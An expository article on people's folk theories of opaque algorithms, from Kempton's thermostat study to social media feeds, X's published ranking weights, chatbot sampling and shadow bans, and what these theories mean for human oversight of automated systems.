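# Folk theories of opaque algorithms and what they mean for human oversight

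## What folk theories of algorithms are and what human oversight means

A folk theory of an algorithm is a person's informal explanation, based on experience and hearsay, of how an automated system works when they cannot inspect its rules. People hold such theories about social media feeds, the filters that hide or remove posts, and chatbots, and they act on them, for instance by avoiding certain words or adding a favourite phrase to every request. Researchers who study how people use computers have collected these theories since the early 2010s. Human oversight is the monitoring of automated systems by people who can recognise failures and intervene. Folk theories bear on oversight because anyone who watches a system for faults needs some idea of what it is doing.

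A case from August 2026 shows what such a theory looks like. On the 13th, the social network X published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the numerical weights it attaches to likes, replies and other reactions. The same day, an X user, Ryan Malk, told his readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link is worth forty likes, that one report can destroy a post, and that most people stay invisible because they still chase likes. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, put the forty-to-one ratio in the headline of a Russian news story. Other people divided the weight of a report (234) by the weight of a like (0.5) and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights are in the code, but the conclusion does not follow from them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, explains that the weight of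 a report multiplies the system's guess that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has already received.

### Folk theories and mental models

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) used the word "folk" because a social group shares the theory and its members learn it from daily life or from each other, and "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasted folk theories with those that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare (2011) described a folk theory as an intuitive account of cause and effect that people build to understand and change what happens around them.

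Researchers who study algorithms have not settled on one definition of a folk theory. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) counted four definitions in use. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on, among other things, how causal that knowledge has to be. The choice of definition affects what a researcher will find. Someone who feels only that a mysterious influence meddles with their feed has a folk theory under the looser definitions, but arguably not under Gelman and Legare's.

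A mental model is narrower. It is a person's inner picture of a system, used to predict how the system will respond to an input. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguished it from the conceptual model, the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher draws up. A user's model is usually inaccurate, but it has to work, and the user keeps adjusting it until it does. The user also has to be able to run the model by imagining an action and working out the result. Norman found people rather bad at this. Their models had gaps, faded when they stopped using a device, and got mixed up with their models of similar devices. The people he watched using pocket calculators always cleared the machine before a new problem, often pressing the button several times, although only the simplest type needed clearing. Some of them called such habits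 superstitions, but Norman thought the habits fairly sensible, since one rule for every machine saves the user from remembering which ones need clearing.

Folk theories include beliefs about the motives of a system's builders as well as its inputs and outputs. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of believing that a platform's goals conflict with the user's own. "They bury my posts so that I will pay for advertising" is a folk theory. Any predictions the user draws from it about how the platform will rank a new post, with or without a link, are part of the user's mental model. Researchers mostly gather folk theories through interviews and care more about what they can learn about the user than about whether the theories are true. They tend to measure mental models instead. Popowski and colleagues,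 for example, show people a ranked feed and then ask which of two new posts the same algorithm would place higher. The share of correct answers is the mental model's predictive accuracy.

### Kempton's thermostats

Kempton's study of home heating had nothing to do with computers, but it is a good place to begin because the case is simple. Engineers understand heating systems completely, and people don't have to pass an exam to use them. A household acts on its theory by turning a single dial, so a machine can record what people do. Kempton drew on exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households, closer interviews with 12 people, and two years of hourly thermostat readings from 26 New Jersey townhouses.

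He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it at the set point. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal: the further he pushed it, the more power the system put out. He thought the human operator kept the temperature steady by matching the heat coming in to the heat leaking away.

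The theories disagree about ordinary situations, and the valve theory does better than an engineer might expect.

| Situation | Valve theory predicts | Feedback theory predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a cold house and turns the dial far past the wanted temperature | The house warms faster | The furnace runs longer at the same rate | The air warms no faster, but the extra heat makes a chilled person comfortable sooner |
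| The weather turns colder and nobody touches the dial | The house gets colder | The temperature holds | In many houses the outlying rooms get colder |
| The household lowers the dial overnight | The furnace burns less fuel | Nothing definite about fuel | The furnace burns less fuel, because a cooler house loses less heat |

The last row matters most for the heating bill. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, saw no point in turning the thermostat down at night because the furnace would burn even more fuel reheating everything in the house. He was right about how the thermostat works but wrong about the fuel it would save. Kempton roughly estimated that changes in thermostat use since the 1973 oil embargo were saving Americans $5 billion a year, and he worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory might remove their reason for turning the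 heat down at night.

The valve theory also has drawbacks, because people who hold it keep adjusting the thermostat to balance incoming heat against leakage. In one of the New Jersey houses, someone changed the setting at least hourly whenever the household was awake, over a range from 61 to 85 °F. These adjustments waste effort, and they waste fuel when the person forgets to turn the dial back down.

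Kempton seems a little generous to the valve theory. Someone who knows that the dial sets a target temperature can still set it higher for half an hour because they are cold. The husband's mistake was about heat loss through the walls, which neither theory covers. Kempton grants that the feedback theory would give the right answer if a theory of heat loss were added, but he argues that most people will not bother to add one, and that the valve theory leads them to the right setting without it.

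People might call a theory good because it describes the mechanism, predicts what the system will do, or leads to useful action, and these cases show that a theory need not do all three. For night-time heating, the valve theory misdescribes the mechanism but correctly predicts fuel use and saves money. The husband described the mechanism correctly, but his prediction was wrong and would have cost him money. In the cold house, the valve theory's prediction is wrong because the air warms no faster, but the person who turns the dial up (and later back down) is still better off.

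Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people believe. Bill thought a high setting would heat the house faster, but he sometimes avoided it because of what he called a Calvinist feeling that it was sinful. At those times he used the dial just as someone who held the feedback theory would. Kempton had no interviews from the New Jersey houses, and he admits that constant adjustment might reflect a couple who disagreed about the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households barely touched the controls, which is consistent with almost any theory.

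Kempton's estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory rests on thin evidence. Of the 12 informants he questioned closely, two held the theory in full and at least three more held it in part. He added a Welsh survey of 38 houses, in which 62% of residents expected a cold house to warm faster with the dial at full, and a survey of 43 students in Massachusetts. Later work supports the general finding more than the exact division. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* found distinct and inaccurate models among British householders, and looked for timer and switch theories as well as Kempton's two.

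A folk theory that doesn't fit one machine may fit a newer one. *Thermostats mental models and physics* (2013), a blog post by the owner of a furnace with a modulating gas valve, observes that the valve theory, the idea that a higher thermostat setting makes a furnace heat faster, applies again in houses with this kind of furnace.

### Why feeds, moderation and chatbots are hard to learn from outside

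An algorithm is opaque when the people it affects cannot inspect its rules because of secrecy, complexity or both. When X released an earlier version of its code in January 2026, it withheld the weights, citing security. Users soon posted threads claiming that the system rewarded video or punished people who strayed from their niche. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun on these threads: "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released." The August release removed much of the secrecy, but the system is still complex because a large neural network now does the ranking. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that earlier code revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model, where a reader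 of the code cannot see it.

Feed ranking is the automated choice and ordering of the posts a user sees. According to the notes that X (2026) published with its code, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from strangers that match the user's past activity, and discards duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. The network then estimates the probability that this user will take each of some fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it, and the system adds them up:

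score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

Suppose that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. With the August weights of 0.5, 5 and −234, the post scores about 0.098. If a second viewer differs only in having a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the post scores −0.134 for that viewer and drops to the bottom. Both scores are computed before either viewer has done anything, and the post's author doesn't see them.

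Because of this personalisation, two friends who compare feeds are comparing rankings made for different people. The weights also change, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after a release in 2023. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of a chatbot, counted four changes to the weight for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, which took it from −43.2 to −55.72. By then a like weighed 0.708, so even the faulty calculation that gave 468 likes would have given about 330. Mick also found a new rule that removes the points for predicted shares from posts that ask for shares, though he could not confirm that X had switched it on. If X has, a user who learned the forty-to-one ratio and began asking readers to copy the link may be worse off as a result.

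Automated moderation decides whether a post may appear at all. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to be spam or a threat, for example. The platform acts when the estimate passes a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more spam but also more innocent posts. On X, according to JOPR, the visibility rules can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it, and 26 of the checks don't apply to readers who follow the author. The same post can therefore be hidden from strangers but visible to followers, so an author can't rule out filtering by asking a follower to check. An author whose post gets few likes can't tell whether a filter dropped it, the ranking model predicted little interest, or people saw it and scrolled on.

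Chatbots add randomness. A chatbot's language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(score/temperature). The program then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature is a setting, and lowering it makes the draw favour the highest-scoring token more strongly. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the better one has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Each draw affects the ones after it, so the same request can produce a good answer and then a bad one. If a chatbot gets a task right seven times in ten, a user who adds a polite phrase after a failure and tries again will succeed seven times in ten even if the phrase does nothing, which is how a superstition might start. Hidden instructions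 from the provider, notes carried over from earlier conversations and unannounced changes of model make the user's experience even harder to interpret.

### Two kinds of oversight

Some people oversee a system because it is their job or their duty. For example, a moderator reviews what a filter has removed, and a driver watches a car that steers itself part of the time. These people can intervene, and they form folk theories like everyone else. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous vehicles, stresses that the stakes are higher for a theory about a car, which concerns safety, than for one about a recommendation feed, which concerns fairly minor decisions.

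Users and the wider public oversee systems in a looser sense, by noticing faults and reporting them. They cannot stop a system themselves and must persuade a company, a court or a regulator to act. Their numbers and variety help, since a fault that affects one kind of account may be visible only to the people who own such accounts. X says it wants this sort of help, and Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that its head of product, Keith Coleman, gave outside auditing and criticism as the purpose of the August release. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that the company also began to let users who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels on their account and posts. Commenters there objected that nobody outside X can verify that the published code is the code it runs.

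Kempton remarked that a theory useful for designing thermostats may not be a good one for using them. Oversight differs from both design and use because the overseer has to notice when the system goes wrong. Whether people's theories about opaque algorithms are good enough for that depends on how often the theories are true, what habits they produce, and whether explanations from the system improve them. It also depends on who the overseers are, and on what the law and a reasonable idea of control require of them.

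## Interview studies of how people explain social media feeds

Many people who used Facebook in the mid-2010s had no theory of how it chose posts, because they did not know that it left any out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whom they selected to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and social class. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own Facebook News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 expected that it would. They thought that if they missed a friend's post, it was because they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

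The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, an application they had built for the study. One column listed everything the participant's friends had posted over the past week or less, and a second listed only the posts that Facebook had placed in the feed. Eleven of the 25 participants found that they had been wrong about friends who never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and one thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Some had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," one said, on finding posts that Facebook had probably hidden. Because these users didn't know about the filter, they had blamed its effects on their friends and couldn't complain about it.

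The other 15 had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven reasoned that with so many friends posting there had to be a filter (some did both). They opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for those who didn't know. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook shows such people how many users each post reaches, so they could see that some posts reached more than others. Awareness didn't vary noticeably with years of membership or with the share of friends' posts that Facebook hid. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn about an algorithm by doing things with it, and learn little from exposure alone. That is plausible, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of exposure. Awareness could also cause the activity, since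 someone who knows about a filter has more reason to change the settings.

Many participants were angry at first, but by the end of the session 21 of the 40 appreciated the filter, often because the hidden posts turned out to be birthday greetings and chatter between other people. When the researchers invited participants to correct Facebook's choices, they changed the visibility of 43% of their friends but only 17% of the individual posts. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 of them said they had begun to influence what they saw. Some switched to the chronological view. Ten changed how they interacted with their friends, for instance by liking a post so that its author would keep appearing, or by liking less because each like had consequences. A few liked their own posts to spread them further. One woman stopped using Facebook because she felt it had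 lied to her, but 24 of the 30 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before.

### Ten theories of one feed

As participants looked through FeedVis, they talked about the patterns they saw and revised their explanations. Eslami and colleagues published these explanations as ten folk theories in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). The table gives the main ones, drawing on Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* and on notes from a talk by Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017).

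| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you like and click on someone's posts, the more you see of that person |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Narcissus | You see more from friends who resemble you |
| Format | Some kinds of post, such as photos, do better than others |
| Control panel | Your own settings determine what you see |
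| Loud and quiet friends | Facebook holds back people who post constantly, so that they don't bury everyone else |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra exposure |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything about you and chooses accordingly |
| Randomness | There is no pattern |

Several of these theories could be true at once. Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose posts at the time, so a theory that names one factor might be correct and still explain very little. The theories also differ in how much they rule out. Someone who believes in personal engagement expects a friend to fade from the feed after a month without likes, and would have to reconsider if the friend's posts kept appearing. The Eye of Providence theory is compatible with any feed. One man told the researchers that Facebook must have perceived his political leanings, since it showed him friends' "very liberal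 posts". He might have seen the same posts just because he had liberal friends, even if Facebook had known nothing about him.

According to Joho the Blog, Karahalios thought only the personal engagement and control panel theories were useful, because they gave people something to do. (The blogger warns that she spoke quickly and that his notes are unreliable.) The valve theory of the thermostat would also count as useful by that standard.

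Designers call visible hints of a system's inner workings "seams", and a seamless interface hides them. Eslami and colleagues' 2016 paper reports that people who used FeedVis, a seamful design, quickly developed theories. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), a later paper on transparency, adds that the design let people form several theories and compare them more easily. This makes sense because an ordinary feed contains only the posts that Facebook selected. A user who suspects that popularity decides everything can find popular posts there but can't look for popular posts that Facebook left out. With both columns in view, a hidden post with hundreds of likes counts against the theory.

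All 40 participants saw FeedVis, so the study had no comparison group that discussed the feed for as long without it. Some of the new theories may have come more from the conversation than from the tool. Having more theories also doesn't necessarily mean having better ones, and later experiments on transparency test the quality of theories separately. Eslami afterwards built a similar tool for the review site Yelp. Her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), again reports that many users didn't know an algorithm was at work.

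*Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) matches several of these Facebook theories to what YouTube users said. The users thought other people's viewing and comments affected their recommendations, much as in the global popularity theory. Some also believed that YouTube considered when and where they watched, or that it employed psychological experts, which is close to the Eye of Providence theory.

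### How theories form and grow

People who are asked in an interview how a feed works may make up a theory on the spot. Unsolicited tweets avoid this problem. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one ordered by relevance, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days of the protest. They classified 10,050 by hand and trained a program on those to classify the rest. They defined folk theories more loosely than Gelman and Legare did, counting any informal idea about what the algorithm would do.

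Even so, only 23% of the hand-classified tweets expressed a theory. More than two-thirds of these theories were what the researchers call abstract, predicting that the algorithm would do something unspecified, destroy the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. The remaining 31% were operational, naming something the algorithm would select for, such as popularity, Twitter's own interests or relevance to the reader. Interviews with Facebook users had produced mostly specific theories, which suggests that the setting matters a good deal. Someone answering a researcher's follow-up questions for an hour will supply details that an angry person leaves out of a 140-character tweet. Folk theories probably look more developed in interviews than they are in daily life, and cruder in tweets.

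More specific theories tended to come with more specific complaints. Among the hand-classified tweets that both accused Twitter of acting for money and stated a theory, 69% held that the algorithm would show whatever Twitter wanted people to see. DeVito and colleagues suggest that the theory frames the reaction. They may be right, but they identified the theory and the reaction from the same tweet, and people who give detail about one thing may also tend to give detail about others.

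*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on where these theories come from. It reports 28 interviews with people aged 19 to 25, from in and around one American university, about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, then asked them to arrange the cards to show how the platform decides who sees their posts. The interviewer then offered more cards, with factors from earlier research, and let the participant rearrange everything.

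About nine in ten participants drew on what they had seen on the platform. One exchange student rejected the idea that Instagram uses location, because her feed did not favour her friends in the United States over those in Singapore. Another participant inferred that Facebook must analyse what posts are about, because it has a button for hiding similar content. Half of the participants combined such observations with things they had heard or read elsewhere. One woman had suspected since high school that likes and comments affect the Facebook feed, and she became sure of it when her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, told her so. She treated him as an independent source, but the Reddit poster may have been guessing from the same kind of evidence as she was.

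People also filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions about companies' motives. One participant, who thought Instagram makes money from celebrities, concluded that it must put their posts at the top. She also said that people who rarely post get a boost when they return, because the company is pleased to see them. She had noticed that she got more likes after a break, but her friends might equally have been curious about someone they hadn't heard from for a while.

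DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable and eight rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant stated his theory as fact, called it a guess when the interviewer challenged him, and then rebuilt it with the new cards. Another rejected every new card and said he trusted his own observations. Rigid theories tended to come from people who relied on their own experience of the platform. This is a little worrying, because these people hear least from anyone who might correct them. The count of malleable theories may be too high, because the interviewers told participants that people often mention the factors on the new cards, and a polite student might well feel expected to use them.

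In the same study, everyone who relied only on observation scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, while everyone who relied only on outside information scored below it. Based on the percentages, only three people relied solely on outside information.

DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks, with regular online exercises and interviews at the end. She chose people who had strong reasons to care who saw their posts, such as a user who is out to friends but not to family. All of them knew that algorithms were at work, whereas most of the Champaign participants had not known, although a group with so much at stake is hardly a fair measure of how far the public had caught up. DeVito sorted their theorising into four levels:

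- **Basic awareness.** The person knows that an algorithm does something but not what. One participant drew it as "internet magic".
- **Causal powers.** The person attributes a definite effect to the algorithm, such as deciding which posts friends see and in what order, without saying how it decides.
- **Mechanistic fragments.** The person has a list of factors, such as comments and type of content, and keeps adding to it and changing the weights.
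- **Mechanistic ordering.** The person connects the factors into a procedure. In one participant's diagram, a post that collects likes quickly goes to the top of the feed, and the platform shows any other post to a niche audience chosen on other grounds.

A more detailed theory ranks higher on this scale, even if it is no more accurate. The claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes would rank high because it specifies both the factors and their exact weights.

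DeVito also asked how people notice that a platform has changed. All but three participants described some change in an algorithm, though often without using the word, for example by remarking that old tweets now appeared at the top. They were much worse at telling such changes apart from changes to the interface. When she asked specifically about algorithms, slightly under half of the changes they listed were new features or layouts. One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Both explanations were sensible, and the participant had no way to tell which was right. DeVito counted any change that a participant perceived, whether or not the platform had altered anything, because people adapt to what they perceive.

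### Watchers, machines and strainers

Other researchers have sorted theories by what people imagine an algorithm to be. Siles and colleagues (2020) studied Spotify users in Costa Rica and found two main theories. In one, Spotify is a social being that watches its users and recommends music based on what it sees. In the other, it is a machine that gives good results if the user trains it properly. Someone who holds the first theory might play an embarrassing song in private mode to avoid being watched, while someone who holds the second might skip the song to avoid giving the machine a bad example.

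Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, started from five theories that Ytre-Arne and Moe set out in 2020. In those theories, people see algorithms as confining (they narrow what a person sees), practical (they save effort), reductive (they judge people crudely), intangible (hard to perceive) and exploitative (they serve the company at the user's expense). Prenga and Horneber interviewed 20 Instagram users, found versions of all five, and added three more. Some users thought they could manage their algorithm. Some treated a feed as a sign of its owner's identity and judged other people by it. Others believed the algorithm shaped their opinions and behaviour.

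Researchers who use such lists are stretching the word "theory". A user could hold all eight of these views at once, and most of them are little help in predicting which post will come next. "Exploitative" describes a company's motive and would fit almost any ranking rule. The belief that users can manage their algorithm comes closest to a testable claim, since it implies that the feed will change when they act. The lists are more useful as a guide to what bothers people. For example, *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reports on design workshops with 21 people who had a diagnosed mental illness. The participants believed that feeds ignore emotional context and treat all content as emotionally equal, and they found the results draining. X's published formula fits this belief fairly well, since it has no term for how a post will make a viewer feel.

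In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed TikTok users who believed that the platform's algorithm suppresses posts connected with marginalised groups, for example on grounds of race, body size or sexuality. The researchers call this the identity strainer theory. Some users tried to resist the suppression they perceived by changing what they posted or whom they engaged with. Like the related belief in shadow bans, the theory is a factual claim about unequal treatment. Users can't test it from their own feeds, because they see how their posts perform but not how the same posts would have performed if someone else had made them.

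### Fans who theorise together

Comparisons of that sort are easier for a group, and fans of pop stars in China have organised to make them. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 12 fan clubs, each with at least 100,000 followers. They observed and interviewed 43 "core fans", who plan campaigns, and interviewed 15 general fans, who carry them out. The campaigns are motivated partly by affection for the star and partly by core fans' belief that brands and television producers check a star's social media figures before offering work, so every like might help the star's career.

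Core fans speak of "decoding" an algorithm. They distrust the tutorials that rival fan clubs publish, but they start from them and combine the parts that seem promising. Then they have their own followers try the result, watch what happens and rewrite the instructions. These organisers guess that about 10% of a club's followers join in the daily routine of likes, comments and reposts, and 3% to 5% in more complicated campaigns. In a club of 500,000, 10% would be 50,000 people following a tutorial every day.

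Some of the theories are very detailed. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, ranks comments by a "heat" score but does not explain how it calculates the score. Fans concluded that heat depends on likes, replies and the quality of the accounts involved, so they post hundreds of replies beneath a favourable comment. One core fan told the researchers that this works only for people with a paid membership and "die-hard fan" status, which requires interacting with an account on at least five of the past 30 days. Anyone else who tries it, the fan said, may look like a bot and lower the comment's ranking. Fan clubs that share this theory give opposite instructions. Leaders of clubs for Korean stars let qualified members post the replies because their fans are fewer and easier to organise, while leaders of clubs for Chinese stars tell everyone to stop because their fans are too numerous to control.

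Advice about YouTube also differs. One organiser believed that the site counts only three to five plays of a video per user per day. Chinese fans, who often play a video more than that, therefore log out, while fans abroad stay logged in so that each play counts. Both groups are acting sensibly if YouTube does count plays this way, but they would keep doing the same if it didn't.

The fans repeatedly test and revise their theories, which is more than most individual users do, but they accept weak evidence. A core fan heard from an employee of Weibo's parent company that engaging with the post at the top of a topic would help push the topic onto the trending list. Her club tried it, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new tutorial was useful. She had not compared it with a similar topic promoted using the old method, and thousands of excited people might have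 made the topic trend anyway. On the video site Bilibili, fans had heard that a video needs 100,000 plays within 24 hours to trend, but they found videos that had trended with fewer plays and others that had failed to trend with more. This was evidence against the rumour, but they had no theory to replace it, and one organiser said they could only keep experimenting.

The companies' rule changes are better evidence that fans affect rankings, since the companies probably wouldn't have made them if the campaigns had done nothing. Weibo moved entertainment into a separate trending list in December 2020 after fans had repeatedly pushed their stars onto the main one, and it has revised its heat rules several times. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols in the charts. These changes don't show which instructions in a tutorial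 worked, however, and each new rule can make an old tutorial useless.

In Xiao and colleagues' study, two of the researchers spent an hour or two each weekday liking, reposting and commenting alongside the fans, and core fans sometimes built the researchers' suggestions into their plans. This gave the researchers access to discussions that outsiders never see, but it also means they helped shape some of the collective theory they recorded.

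### What people say and what the feed does

Interviews are a good way to learn what a theory contains, and often where it came from. Researchers could not have learned from click logs that a woman took her boyfriend's word as confirmation, or that a missing post had made someone doubt a friendship. Interviews also connect theories to behavior, because people can explain why they liked a post that they didn't enjoy. This connection is weaker when it relies on memory alone. Twenty-one people told Eslami and colleagues that they had begun to steer their feeds, but the researchers had recently taught them about the filter, and nobody checked their reports.

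It is hard to tell from such small groups how common a theory is. The 40 people in Champaign were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the share of users who didn't know about the filter could have been anywhere from just under half to about three-quarters. Most of the later studies recruited students, volunteers or people with a particular reason to care. Surveys can reach more people. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors that described Facebook's and Twitter's feeds, then used surveys of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. But a metaphor captures little of what somebody believes, and a person who picks one from a list may never have thought of it before.

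The interviews provide very little evidence about whether the theories are true. When participants asked DeVito and colleagues whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they didn't know, and they had no accurate model of the platform to compare with the cards. One participant in that study, a student from India, believed that hashtags mainly determined who saw his Instagram posts. He began using more of them and got more attention from the friends he wanted to reach. The researchers call such a theory "good enough" because it served his purpose. But he might also have been posting better photographs by then, or have gained followers, and an interview can't separate these causes. Even FeedVis could prove only that a seemingly silent friend had been posting all along, not why Facebook had hidden her posts. Finding out why requires changing one thing at a time and observing how the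 feed changes.

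## Shadow bans as users report them and as audits measure them

A shadow ban is a reduction in the visibility of an account or post that the platform does not announce to its author. The author still sees the post as usual and has to guess why so few people respond. People disagree about which reductions count. According to *Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022), Reddit and Twitter have defined the term narrowly, as making a user's posts invisible to everyone else. Nicholas and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, interviewed people who believed they had been shadow banned. The interviewees also used the term for milder measures, such as leaving a post out of hashtag results, leaving a name out of search suggestions, or ranking someone's posts lower in a feed. A company that takes all of these milder measures can still truthfully deny that it shadow bans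 anyone in the narrow sense.

### Who suspects a shadow ban, and on what grounds

In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced content moderation, asking how they thought it worked and what they had done to seek redress. She found that moderation affected them in ways that went far beyond freedom of expression, and she proposed that platforms use it to educate users instead of punishing them. Because the sample included only people who had experienced moderation, we can't tell from the survey how common these beliefs about moderation are among users in general.

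In CDT's US survey, 9.2% of social media users believed that a platform had shadow banned them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook, 4.1% for Twitter, 3.8% for Instagram and 3.2% for TikTok. The survey's sample probably contains a far larger share of these believers than the population does, because the questionnaire, CDT (2022), set a target of 300 so that there would be enough of them to question in detail. Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* reports that 274 of the 1,205 people surveyed were believers, but that share, 23%, is therefore probably much too high as an estimate for the population.

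The 9.2% counted as believers includes both people who said they had "known" that a platform was blocking their posts and people who could not be sure but "had a feeling or suspected" it.

People who believed they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender, according to *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, Thakur's message to fellow researchers when CDT published the results. They most often thought the platform had acted because of their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites the survey's finding that the most common sign was a drop in likes, comments or other engagement, at 44%, while 42% had looked for their posts from a second account and not found them. Respondents could choose two answers, so some may have reported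 both. Searching from a second account is a much better test than watching engagement, which can drop for many reasons, because it directly checks whether a post appears where it should.

Interviews show users' reasoning in more detail. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, sexual and gender minorities, each of whom had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. All 24 thought that platforms were biased against marginalised users, which is unsurprising given how they were selected. One participant suspected that Facebook was limiting the reach of their political posts about trans issues. They asked their Facebook friends to like the posts, received few likes, and vaguely blamed an overaggressive algorithm. The test is weak because friends may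 have seen the posts and not liked them.

Another participant combined two theories. They thought that TikTok removes videos from small accounts more readily than from large ones, and that most large accounts belong to white people, so TikTok favours white creators. If both premises are true, the unequal outcome follows even if nobody at TikTok intended it and the software holds no information about race. Companies sometimes respond to accusations about outcomes by describing their systems' inputs. *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* (Cotter, 2020) quotes the reply of YouTube's chief executive when Black creators accused the site of discrimination: "It's not like our systems understand race". That may well be true, but the creators could still be right that the outcomes are discriminatory.

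At least one of the theories in Mayworm and colleagues' study later received official support. After Instagram removed a nonbinary participant's topless selfie, the participant concluded that the nudity policy itself discriminated against trans and nonbinary people. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, later overturned the removal of two posts in which trans and nonbinary users were raising money for chest surgery. It also recommended that Meta clarify the policy so that it would not impose conventional views of gender on their bodies. The participant had some advantages over people who suspect a shadow ban, because Instagram had published the rule and the photograph was plainly gone.

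Because users cannot see removals, they share what evidence they have. *What are you doing, TikTok?* (Delmonaco, Mayworm and colleagues, 2024) reports that marginalised users develop theories of shadow bans together and test one another's suspicions. UMSI's *Shadowbanning* (2024), a news item from the University of Michigan, where the study originated, notes that Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all distanced themselves from the practice or denied it. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, users in such interview studies treat a gap in views between two comparable posts as definitive proof. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on diaries and interviews with eight marginalised creators and describes their attempts to cope with suspected bans as invisible, unpaid labour.

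### Coded language and its costs

Algospeak is coded wording that users adopt because they believe a moderation system penalises the plain word. It was the most common response to moderation among the people Mayworm and colleagues interviewed. Interviewees replaced words related to politics or their identities with slang, abbreviations or deliberate misspellings, expecting software to miss the substitutes and human readers to understand them.

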